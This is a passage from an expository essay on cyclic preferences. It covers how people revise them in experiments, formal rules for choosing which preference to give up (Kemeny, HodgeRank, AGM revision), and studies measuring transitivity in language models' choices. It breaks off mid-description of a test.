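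There are two stronger reasons for caution about the 66%. Participants couldn't report indifference, so some of the apparent cycles may have come from people who didn't mind which lottery they got and lost nothing by changing their answers. Also, only participants who had asked for their choices to be transitive could revise the ones that weren't, so the 66% leaves out anyone who rejected the rule and chose in a cycle on purpose.

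*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports results from a modified version of the experiment that tested transitivity and three other rules. The share of participants who wanted a rule ranged from about 40% to over 80%, depending on the rule. Nearly 70% of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional. These figures combine all four rules, so they don't show how people treat transitivity specifically, but they weaken the general claim that most violations are mistakes. A reanalysis of the original data does support that claim for transitivity and one other rule, but not for the rest.

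None of this shows which of the three choices people changed. Nielsen and Rehbeck say they didn't design the experiment to compare original and revised choices, because they picked the lotteries to provoke violations. The display may also have influenced which choice people changed. It presented transitivity as two choices by the participant followed by a third determined by the rule, and explained the conflict by saying that the rule would have given a different choice. This makes the third choice look like the mistake, although any of the three could have been in that position.

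In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people, which tested the independence axiom, one participant noticed that the inconsistent choices had been the hardest to make and changed them all to follow the rule. If this is typical, people give up the preferences they are least sure of.

### Running money pumps on people

Other experimenters have made people lose money through their inconsistencies. Most of this work concerns preference reversal, which involves a long shot with a small chance of a large prize and a safer bet with a larger chance of a smaller prize. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

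Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot but values the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. They prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safer bet, which is a cycle. They could remove the cycle by choosing the long shot, valuing the long shot less, or valuing the safer bet more.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran money pumps on people with this pattern. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) summarise the results in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. Participants whose choices and prices conflicted had to make a cycle of trades that lost them money. When they faced the same bets again, they quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided the pattern with new bets, so they had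 not just memorised safe answers to the original ones.

Loomes and colleagues describe later experiments by Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and others in which hypothetical examples of money pumps had the same effect as real losses. The effect also carried over to imaginary bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. This suggests that people can learn from the money-pump argument without losing money.

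In these experiments, people mainly responded by lowering the price they put on the long shot. In the example above, this means giving up the preference for the long shot over $5 and keeping the other two, which puts $5 first, the safer bet second and the long shot last. But being money-pumped also tended to lower the prices people later put on unlikely prizes in general, even where no reversal was possible. They may have become warier of long shots without working out which of their preferences was wrong.

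People seem to learn less from ordinary trading. Loomes and colleagues had people trade repeatedly in markets where nobody exploited their inconsistencies, and preference reversal did not fade. An earlier experiment of this kind had found a decline, but Loomes and colleagues think this could be because people's prices drift towards the market prices they have just seen. In the auctions used in that experiment, the market price is usually below what most sellers ask, so this drift lowers the prices people put on bets, especially the long shot, because they are less sure what it is worth. A reversal can therefore disappear because people have moved towards a market price that is no guide to the bet's value.

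### From how people revise to how they should

Some economists have hoped that experiments of this kind could help show what is rational. Mongin reconstructs such a view from the work of Maurice Allais, after whom the paradox is named. On this view, rational people try to make their choices fit general rules they are prepared to defend. An experimenter could therefore let people choose, ask which rules they accept on reflection, exclude those whose final choices break the rules they accepted, and see what the others choose.

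People's choices may depend on whether they first choose or first consider the arguments. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the usual Allais choices after they had chosen, then let them choose again, and 17 out of 29 chose as Allais would have. They asked other people to rate the same arguments before choosing. These people's ratings tended to favour Allais, but their choices clearly went the other way. Mongin reports that Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile the two results and drew no conclusion.

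Cycles would pose a further problem even if every procedure gave the same result. Anyone who accepts transitivity and removes their cycle passes the test, whichever preference they gave up. The experimenter would exclude people who keep their cycles but would have no grounds for preferring one repaired order to another.

Most people resolve the cycle by lowering the price they put on the long shot, but this is the right revision only if that price was too high. There is some reason to think it was. On a common explanation, asking people for a price in dollars makes them focus too much on the size of the prize, which raises the price of the long shot most. If the preference expressed by that price arose this way, it deserves less trust than the other two, and would even if most people had chosen to keep it.

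## Formal rules for choosing which preference to give up

The argument for distrusting the price people put on a long-shot bet relies on a theory of how they set that price. Often there is no comparable theory of how an agent formed its preferences. Voting theorists, statisticians and computer scientists have devised rules that don't need one. These rules choose which preference to give up based on the pattern of the preferences alone or on how often the agent acts on each.

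The invented system picks A over B 90 times out of 100, B over C 70 times and C over A 55 times. The best-known rules agree on what its first choice should be but not on which preferences it should revise.

### Reversing the weakest preferences

The margin of a preference is the number of times the system picks the preferred option minus the number of times it picks the other one. Here the margins are 80, 40 and 10. The weakest-link rule removes all cycles by reversing the preferences with the smallest total margin. With three options there are only six orders to compare:

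| Order | Preferences reversed | Total margin reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 10 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 40 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 50 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 80 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 90 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 120 |

The rule reverses C over A and gives the order A, B, C. It needs the margins to do this. Slater's rule, which *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026)

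 in effect uses to measure how inconsistent a language model's choices are, only counts reversals, and three of the six orders need just one.

Voting theorists call the weakest-link rule Kemeny's rule, after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959 for combining many voters' rankings into one. Unlike Slater's rule, it takes account of the size of each majority, as *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) explains. Kemeny himself defined it in terms of disagreements, without mentioning margins. The rule selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where a voter disagrees once for each pair of options they would put the other way round.

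*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) shows why the two definitions always select the same ranking. Suppose 60 voters rank the options A, B, C; 45 rank them C, A, B; and 25 rank them B, C, A. The majorities then have margins of 80 for A over B, 40 for B over C, and 10 for C over A, like the system's preferences. Every ranking disagrees with at least the minority on each pair, which makes 25 + 45 + 60 = 130 disagreements. Overruling a majority adds its margin to that number. The totals are therefore 140 for A, B, C; 170 for C, A, B; and 210 for B, C, A.

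Computer scientists call the same task the minimum feedback arc set problem. They draw an arrow from each preferred option to the option it beats, label the arrow with the margin, and look for the set of arrows that removes every cycle when reversed and has the smallest total margin.

With more than three options, it matters that the rule adds margins up. Suppose an agent has these preferences:

- A over B, B over C and A over C, each with a margin of 90.
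- D over A, with a margin of 50.
- B over D and C over D, each with a margin of 30.

If the agent breaks each cycle at its weakest preference, it reverses B over D and C over D, which puts D first. But those two margins total 60, so Kemeny's rule reverses D over A instead, which puts D last. Which result is better depends on whether two weak preferences can outweigh a stronger one. They plausibly can if they are independent evidence that D is a poor option, but not if both come from the same mistake about D.

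### Why large cases are hard

Three options have six possible orders, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Some methods avoid checking every order, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast on every large case could also be used to quickly solve a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The problem is hard because one preference can belong to many cycles, so the best place to break one cycle depends on how the agent breaks the others.

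Peters proved in July 2026 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with only three voters, settling a question that had been open for 25 years. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the central construction, and Peters simplified it with further help from AI. Every majority in the construction is two to one, so the problem is hard even when all margins are equal. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) points out that Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule select the same orders in that case.

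This doesn't matter for someone choosing between three flats, but it does for researchers who compare hundreds of options, and they usually settle for an approximation. A common one builds the order step by step. It puts any option that loses to no other remaining option at the front, and any that beats no other remaining option at the back. If there are no such options, it next places the one whose wins most exceed its losses. In the running example, with margins as weights, A is 70 ahead, B is 40 behind and C is 30 behind. A goes first, and B follows because it beats C. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) uses a procedure of this type to remove cycles from the combined verdicts of several language models.

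### Finding the best-fitting scores

Another approach gives every option a score and makes the differences in score match the margins as closely as possible. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, do this by least squares. With margins as fractions of 100 askings, the method looks for the scores that minimise

(s(A) − s(B) − 0.8)² + (s(B) − s(C) − 0.4)² + (s(C) − s(A) − 0.1)².

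When the system has answered every question equally often, the solution is simple. Each option's score is the sum of its margins, with defeats counting as negative, divided by the number of options:

- A scores (0.8 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.233.
- B scores (0.4 − 0.8) / 3 = −0.133.
- C scores (0.1 − 0.4) / 3 = −0.100.

The order is A, C, B. Counting total wins gives the same order, with 135 for A, 85 for C and 80 for B. Because each pair came up 100 times, the Bradley–Terry scores must also follow the order of total wins. The fitted model predicts that the system will pick A over B 68% of the time (90% observed), C over B 52% (30% observed) and A over C 67% (45% observed).

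C finishes above B because of their results against A. B loses to A 90 times out of 100, while C beats A 55 times, which is just enough to outweigh C's clear loss to B. If the system had picked C over A only 50 times, B and C would have tied at 80 wins. Second place therefore depends on a narrow preference that may be due to chance.

The result also depends on the scale. Jiang and colleagues allow margins to be expressed as log-odds, the scale used in the Bradley–Terry model. On that scale, least squares gives A a score of 0.67, C −0.22 and B −0.45, and C would stay ahead of B even if the system split its choices evenly between C and A.

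| Rule | Order | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest reversals (Slater) | A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B | Any one |
| Smallest total margin (Kemeny) | A, B, C | C over A |
| Least squares | A, C, B | B over C, C over A |
| Total wins, Bradley–Terry | A, C, B | B over C, C over A |

Kemeny's rule and the scores agree about A partly by luck. Suppose the system picks A over B 70 times and B over C 90 times, and everything else stays the same. Kemeny's rule still gives A, B, C, but B now has 120 wins and A only 115. Jiang and colleagues report a theorem by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin about Kemeny's rule and the Borda count, the voting rule that corresponds to total wins. Kemeny's first choice always ranks above Kemeny's last choice in the Borda order, and the Borda first choice always ranks above the Borda last choice in Kemeny's order. Nothing else about the two orders has to match.

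Kemeny's rule gives a more stable order when an option is removed. Without A, its order A, B, C becomes B, C. Ranking by total wins gives A, C, B, but if A is removed and the scores are recalculated, B moves ahead of C because the system prefers B to C by 70 to 30. An agent that revised its preferences by total wins might have to revise them again whenever its options changed.

### How much of the data a ranking explains

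Jiang and colleagues want a ranking to come with a "certificate of reliability", which they get by splitting the margins into two parts. The rankable part consists of the differences between the fitted scores, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. The method is called HodgeRank, after the Hodge theory it uses.

| Preference | Margin | Rankable part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.800 | 0.367 | 0.433 |
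| B over C | 0.400 | −0.033 | 0.433 |
| C over A | 0.100 | −0.333 | 0.433 |

The rankable part adds up to zero around the cycle, as differences between scores must. The cyclic part has the same value at every step from A to B to C and back to A. It accounts for about 70% of the sum of squares of the system's margins, and the scores explain the other 30%. If all three margins were equal, the cyclic part would account for them entirely and all three scores would be zero. Three orders would then tie under Kemeny's rule, while least squares would rate the options as equally good.

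A trader can use the same arithmetic to find a money pump in currencies. If the trader can swap dollars for euros, euros for yen, and yen for dollars, the logarithms of the three exchange rates should add up to zero. If they don't, the trader can profit by going round the circle in one direction.

With many options, the split can also show where the inconsistency is. Jiang and colleagues imagine a crowd of gourmets who reach no consensus about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or about caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Most of the inconsistency is then within small groups of similar foods, so we can trust the ranking of the groups without trusting the order inside each one.

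When the cyclic part is large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to treat the ranking as more informative than the cycle. They also don't assume that the cycle is noise, since even one person can produce it by judging options on several criteria, as the flat-hunter does. By this standard, the running example has no good ranking, though A, C, B is the best available.

### What kind of error each rule expects

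One way to defend a rule is to suppose that the system has a true order and sometimes gives a wrong answer. If mistakes are equally likely for every pair of options, Kemeny's rule gives the most probable order. Here that is A, B, C, which conflicts with 95 of the system's 300 answers, fewer than any other order. In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes are more likely between options that are close in value, so how B and C do against A is evidence about how they compare with each other.

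Neither assumption fits the running example. If errors were equally common for all pairs, about 32 answers out of 100 for each pair would go against the order A, B, C. The actual numbers are 10, 30 and 55. The Bradley–Terry predictions are no closer, so these figures give little reason to prefer either rule's account of the errors.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025), which studies language models that judge other models' answers, gives a different argument for small repairs. A comparison that belongs to many cycles is more likely to be a mistake, because a false comparison conflicts with many true ones. In the example with four options above, D over A is the only preference in all three cycles, so it is the most likely mistake. In a single cycle of three options, each preference belongs to one cycle, so the argument doesn't help choose between them.

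All these arguments assume a true order that the answers can get wrong. This is reasonable when the comparisons are measurements. *TadA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for protein engineering, combines comparisons of protein variants from 31 rounds of experiments and removes a set of conflicting comparisons with low total weight. The weights come from ratios in the sequencing data, and larger ratios are less vulnerable to measurement noise. Here a true order exists, because one variant is more active than another whatever the data suggest. It is less clear that an agent with cyclic preferences has a true underlying order, and if it doesn't, no repair can be the one most likely to be correct.

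### Revising when a new preference arrives

Logicians start from the AGM theory of belief revision rather than from choice frequencies. The theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, describes how to accept new information while giving up as few old beliefs as possible.

Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, consider a streaming service that believes a customer prefers an arthouse film (A) to a biopic (B) and the biopic to a comedy (C). The customer then says that the comedy is better than the arthouse film. The service must accept this, so it can no longer rank the films A, B, C. It can keep A over B and adopt the order C, A, B, or keep B over C and adopt B, C, A. It could also adopt C, B, A, but that would give up both old preferences when giving up one is enough.

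Counting changes doesn't settle the choice between C, A, B and B, C, A, because each disagrees with the old order about two pairs. Haret and Wallner prove that any measure of distance between orders gives the same tie if it meets four mild conditions, such as being the same in both directions and not depending on the names of the options.

They therefore turn to the properties that a revision method should have. In plain words, their postulates are:

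- The new order follows the new preference, and everything else in it comes from the old order or follows by transitivity.
- If the new information contradicts itself, the old order stays.
- The wording of the information makes no difference.
- If a second piece of information fits the result of revising by the first, revising by both together gives the same result as revising by the first.

Haret and Wallner prove that a method satisfies all four exactly when it works as if the agent had ranked its old preferences between neighbours in the old order by how firmly it holds them. The method starts with the new preference and any old ones that don't conflict with it. It then goes down the ranking and adds each preference unless that would complete a cycle.

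The theorem also works in reverse, since an observer can infer the ranking from which preferences survive. It doesn't specify what the ranking should be. In an earlier paper, *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) say they only want to make sure the choice is coherent, whatever it is. That version also permits ties, and an agent that holds both old preferences equally firmly gives up both.

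We can try this on the running example by using the margins as the ranking. The result depends on which preference is new:

| New preference | Old order | Old preference dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | C over A | A, B, C |
| B over C | C, A, B | C over A | A, B, C |
| C over A | A, B, C | B over C | C, A, B |

In the last row, the agent keeps the weakest of the three preferences because it came last. That is sensible if the agent has just learned something about C or A, but hard to defend if an experimenter happened to ask that question at the end.

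### Withdrawing as little as possible

Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, study agents that withdraw preferences instead of ranking them by firmness. They measure change by the number of preferences withdrawn. Withdrawing only the unwanted preference isn't enough, because the agent could infer it again from others.

Their example is Alice, who ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. She learns that bananas are far healthier than apples and now prefers them. She must withdraw her preference for apples over bananas, and also break the two chains that lead back to it, one through pears and one through oranges. That makes three withdrawals, and she can do it in two ways:

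- She stops preferring pears and oranges to bananas. Her new order is bananas, apples, pears, oranges.
- She stops preferring apples to pears and oranges. Her new order is pears, oranges, bananas, apples.

The two repairs are equally small, but bananas come first in one and third in the other. The algorithm that Alechina and colleagues propose always makes the first kind, though they say it could just as well have made the second. What Alice learned would be a good reason to choose between them. If she learned that bananas are very healthy, bananas should move up, and if she learned that apples are unhealthy, apples should move down.

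Withdrawing one preference in this way takes time proportional to the number of options, because the algorithm checks each other option once to see whether it forms a chain. Withdrawing a set of preferences with as few losses as possible is NP-hard, because a choice that causes no extra losses in one withdrawal can cause them in the next. Alechina and colleagues prove this even for an agent whose only attitude is indifference.

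Withdrawing preferences one at a time can remove more than necessary. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, and wants to withdraw A over C and A over B. If it starts with A over C, the algorithm also withdraws B over C to break the chain from A to C through B. It then withdraws A over B, which leaves the agent with no preferences. If the agent had considered both withdrawals together, it could have kept B over C.

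### Is a frequent choice a strong preference?

The weakest-link rule assumes that the preferences a system acts on most consistently are the most important to keep. But an agent can act consistently on a preference that matters little to it. Someone offered $1.00 or $1.01 will take the extra cent nearly every time, yet would lose only a cent by reversing that preference. If revision should sacrifice as little as possible of what the agent values, this may be the first preference to reverse, whereas the rule would reverse it last.

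The way a question is asked can also produce a high frequency. *Bouba Beats Kiki* reports that the order in which a prompt presents two options makes language models' judgements less consistent. Suppose all 100 questions about A and B named A first, and the invented system tends to pick the first option. If the questions were asked in both orders, its average for A over B might fall from 90% to 52%. The margin would then be 4 instead of 80, and the weakest-link rule would reverse the preference for A over B, putting A last instead of first.

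Experimenters can correct only for influences they know about, such as the order of the options. Choice frequencies are better evidence when they stay the same across different wordings.

### Is the smallest change the best one?

The usual argument for small changes is that an agent shouldn't discard more than it must. This is a good principle for beliefs based on evidence, because discarding one loses information. The argument is weaker for a preference that began as a mistake, and none of the rules depends on how a preference began. Tversky's gamblers, for example, may have to reverse four preferences to correct a single habit of ignoring small differences in the odds.

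Minimal change also often fails to select a single repair. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay that compares smallest-change repair with HodgeRank, examines every possible pattern of preferences over up to five options, including patterns with missing preferences. With three options there are on average 2.6 equally small repairs, and with five there are 9.4. Only about 10% of the patterns with five options have a single smallest repair. Missing preferences inflate the number of ties, because the repair has to fill them in, but ties clearly become more numerous as options are added.

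A small repair may also damage preferences that were fine. In the essay's example, someone has consistent preferences over fruit and over dairy products, but not over food in general. Ideally, the repair would preserve the order within each group, but neither method guarantees this. With five options, smallest-change repair preserves a consistent group's order in 97% of repairs on average, compared with 93% for HodgeRank.

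The essay proves that if a method preserves every consistent group in at least one of its repairs, the number of repairs it produces must sometimes grow exponentially with the number of options. Smallest-change repair does keep a group on top if every option in it beats every option outside it.

### Should the order of discovery matter?

Kemeny's rule and least squares consider all the preferences at once, so the result doesn't depend on which conflict the agent notices first. But people and machines often find their conflicts one at a time, and then the order can determine the result.

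In an example from Haret and Wallner's earlier paper, an agent ranks four options in the order A, B, C, D. It holds A over B most firmly, then B over C, and C over D least firmly. It now has to accept two new preferences, D over A and C over A. If it accepts them together, it keeps A over B, has to drop B over C, and can still keep C over D. Its new order is C, D, A, B.

Suppose the agent first learns only about D. It keeps its preferences for A over B and B over C but drops its preference for C over D, so its ranking becomes D, A, B, C. When it then learns about C, it moves C above A but has no reason to move it above D, so it ends with D, C, A, B. The agent has received the same information but has a different first choice. Haret and Wallner's fourth postulate doesn't exclude this, because it applies only when the second piece of information is consistent with the result of the first revision.

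An agent could avoid the problem by remembering its original preferences and starting again from them whenever it finds a new conflict. This takes more memory and computation, and with many options it runs into the NP-hard problem again. It is still the better policy when the agent acquired its preferences in an arbitrary order. If later preferences come from more experience, the agent can give them more weight for that reason, rather than just because they are later.

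### Asking which preference has the worst grounds

A rule could instead drop the preference that the agent has the weakest reasons for. Alechina and colleagues mention a model by their coauthor Fenrong Liu that represents reasons alongside preferences and allows changes to either. *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (2025) describes a similar approach for databases that contain contradictions. Users write rules, such as preferring recent facts or facts from trusted sources, and say which rules matter more. If the resulting preferences form a cycle, the system gives priority to those from the more important rules.

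Such a rule can give a very different ranking in the running example. Suppose the system picks A over B because A has a familiar name, and its other two choices reflect what the options are like. Then the preference for A over B has the worst grounds, although it has the largest margin. Dropping it gives the ranking B, C, A, which overrides a margin eight times as large as the one the weakest-link repair overrides. If the familiar name also helps A against C, the case for putting A last is even stronger.

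The rule also explains why a good repair sometimes gives up more preferences than breaking the cycle requires, since preferences that share a faulty ground should all go. Alice can also use the rule to decide which way to move her bananas, which she couldn't do by counting how many preferences each repair withdraws.

The weakness of Haret and Wallner's method is that it needs information the other rules don't. An observer who has only the figures 90, 70 and 55 can't apply it. An agent that knows its reasons may find them equally good, as the flat-hunter did. Or it may trust its first preference more than its second, its second more than its third, and its third more than its first, in which case it can't supply the cycle-free ranking of preferences that the method needs.

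## Tests of language models for preference cycles

Repair rules use choice frequencies, such as the invented system's 90, 70 and 55. Researchers have now measured such frequencies in language models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Some report that cycles are rare, while others report that no single ranking can explain the choices. Much of the conflict arises because researchers define inconsistency differently.

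### Three standards of consistency

Transitivity is a condition on fixed preferences, but a language model may pick A today and B tomorrow. Researchers therefore use versions of the condition that apply to choice probabilities:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity.** If the system picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then it picks A over C at least half the time.
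- **Strong stochastic transitivity.** In the same situation, the system picks A over C at least as often as it picks A over B, and at least as often as it picks B over C.
- **The mixture condition.** The system could be drawing on several consistent rankings, which keeps the sum of its probabilities for A over B, B over C and C over A between 1 and 2.

Strong stochastic transitivity matters because any single ranking with random errors must satisfy it. Suppose each option has a score, and a larger lead in score never makes the higher option less likely to win. If A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, then A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either. A therefore beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model is one example, but the argument doesn't depend on its formula.

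The three conditions can give different verdicts on the same system:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 95% | Met | Met | Met |
| 90% | 70% | 75% | Met | Broken | Met |
| 90% | 70% | 55% | Met | Broken | Broken |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Broken | Broken | Met |
| 90% | 70% | 45% | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Only the last two rows contain a cycle of majority choices, so a system can break strong stochastic transitivity without having a cycle.

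### Choices between gambles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models. They used three sets of five gambles from Tversky's experiments and two from a later experiment with people. The models chose between every pair of gambles within a set, in both orders. Chances appeared as fractions or percentages, and prizes in three formats. Each question was run with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices.

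Song and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor for each model, gamble set and format to compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. One was that the choice probabilities met a transitivity condition, and the other was that they could take any values. They treated a Bayes factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity. A system with arbitrary choice probabilities is unlikely to meet either condition by luck, because with five gambles only 12% of the possible combinations of choice probabilities meet weak stochastic transitivity and only 5% meet the mixture condition.

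Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 counted against transitivity. Ten of these concerned the mixture condition and one weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Seven of them came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from the format that combined dollar signs with percentages, although every format described the same gambles. Song and colleagues suspect the further training is responsible, but their experiment doesn't establish this.

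The clean record of the base versions, which have learned only to continue text, is also weaker evidence of consistent rankings than it looks. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders, so a model that always picked the first gamble would come out at 50% for every pair. That result would meet both conditions, and it would strongly support the mixture condition because 50% everywhere is well inside the range that a mixture allows. The base versions' results did consistently favour the mixture condition, but we would expect this whether they had consistent rankings or had mostly ignored the gambles.

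### Choices between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the effect of position directly. They offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each letter from the model, so these figures contain no sampling error.

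Their transitivity score uses triples in which the model ranks one portfolio above a second and the second above a third. The score is the share of these triples in which the model also ranks the first above the third. Tossing a coin for the last comparison would give 0.5. Buchanan and Foster also offered two identical portfolios under different letters, and they added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and in risk. Here are the results for five of the models:

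| Model | Transitivity | Even split between identical portfolios | Odds unchanged by a worse third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

A perfectly consistent chooser would score 1 on every measure. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest transitivity of all 12 models, with a cycle in about one triple in seven. The next lowest is Qwen 3 8B, at 0.957.

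The scores in the other two columns are much worse. A score of zero for identical portfolios means the model put nearly all its probability on one letter. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 in the last column means that an option no sensible investor would choose changed the odds by a factor of about 15.

It is fairly easy to have transitive preferences over portfolios of this kind. A formula that rewards expected return and penalises risk accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly the open-weight models prefer one portfolio to another, and a system that scores every portfolio with the same formula cannot have cyclic preferences. The flat-hunter's problem is a harder test because its three criteria each favour a different order.

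Buchanan and Foster also corrected for position before they measured transitivity, by averaging each preference over both orders of presentation. They argue, correctly, that a bias towards one letter is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it could cause losses when they are only nearly identical. Suppose a model picks the portfolio named first whenever two are close in value. A trader who always names his own offer first could swap the model's portfolio for a slightly worse one, then for one slightly worse than that, and so on. This could happen even if the model's corrected preferences were transitive throughout. Revising a preference would not stop these losses, because they come from the way the trader presents the offers.

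Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models on four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a paper on testing AI systems with theorems from economics, reports that the study found widespread violations, but fewer in models that reasoned more before answering. This doesn't contradict the high transitivity scores for portfolios, because a system could violate independence in every test without ever having cyclic preferences.

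### Making one option better

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between statements about the world, on subjects from personal finances to geopolitics. They reported that the choices were transitive and fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a single score, and that larger and more capable models chose more coherently.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute this in *Incoherent Values*. They argue that scores are easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new options. For example, a model that prefers one outcome to another should still do so when the preferred outcome gets better.

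They took statements from Mazeika's collection and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. For example, a ladder about receiving a generator could run from a poor generator to an excellent one. A third model, GPT-5.5, checked whether each step was better than the one below, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

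Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement gives a curve of seven percentages, so each model has 3,000 curves. If a model's preferences are coherent, its curves should never fall as the steps get better.

To see how a dip can reveal a cycle, take an outside statement X and suppose that the model makes these choices:

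- It picks step 4 over X 60% of the time.
- It picks step 5 over X only 40% of the time.
- It picks step 5 over step 4 when it compares them directly.

The model then prefers step 4 to X, X to step 5, and step 5 to step 4. Direct comparisons support the third preference, since the models picked the better of two steps in 91% to 99% of them.

If the dip is from 90% to 80%, both steps beat X, so there is no cycle. But the dip breaks strong stochastic transitivity, because step 5 beats step 4 and should therefore beat X at least 90% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues count both kinds of dip as failures. They report that most choices were near 0% or 100%, which suggests that large dips usually crossed 50%. However, their main score doesn't separate cycles from smaller inconsistencies.

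On average, 59.5% of curves never fell. The table shows the models that they tested both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Curves without a dip, no reasoning | Curves without a dip, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

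Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal and two others slightly, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent. They admit that distillation also makes the effect of size hard to isolate. All the models tested came out before July 2026, so the results don't show whether newer ones do better.

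These scores look much worse than the portfolio scores, partly because a single dip fails the whole curve. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of producing a dip, only about 61% of curves would pass. Llama 3.1 8B had a transitivity score of 0.994 with portfolios, and 60% of its ladder curves passed. The subjects are different too, so the measure probably explains only part of the gap.

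In another respect, the ladder test is lenient, because a model that picks X at every step has a flat curve and passes. This is sometimes reasonable, since X may be better than even the best version of the other outcome. But Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest share of curves without a dip, also has notably flat curves. With reasoning, only 58% of its curves show a statistically clear rise, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which has far more dips. Reasoning also reduced the share of clear rises in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may come from responding less to the steps rather than from ordering them better.

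The base version of GLM-4.5 passes on only 10.1% of its curves. Comparing this figure with those of the other models is unfair, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the base version from the probabilities of its answers instead of counting 20 choices. Under this scoring, a curve can fail because of a dip too small to show up in a count.

They also found large differences between topics. With reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species passed on average, compared with 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but there were only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

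### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random errors around one ranking could explain such inconsistencies. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each:

- Which of two US cities has more people?
- Which of two isotopes has the longer half-life?
- Which of two jokes is funnier?
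- Which of two people should a runaway car kill?

The last task used characters from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's views on how self-driving cars should behave. The models compared every pair of items several times, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

The test for a single noisy ranking works as follows:

1. Rank the items by how often each one wins on average.
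2. For every three items in this order, measure how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity, and average the shortfalls.
3. Find the curve that best predicts the chance of winning from the gap in average wins, with no restriction except that a larger gap never lowers the chance.
4. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from this curve and measure their shortfalls in the same way.

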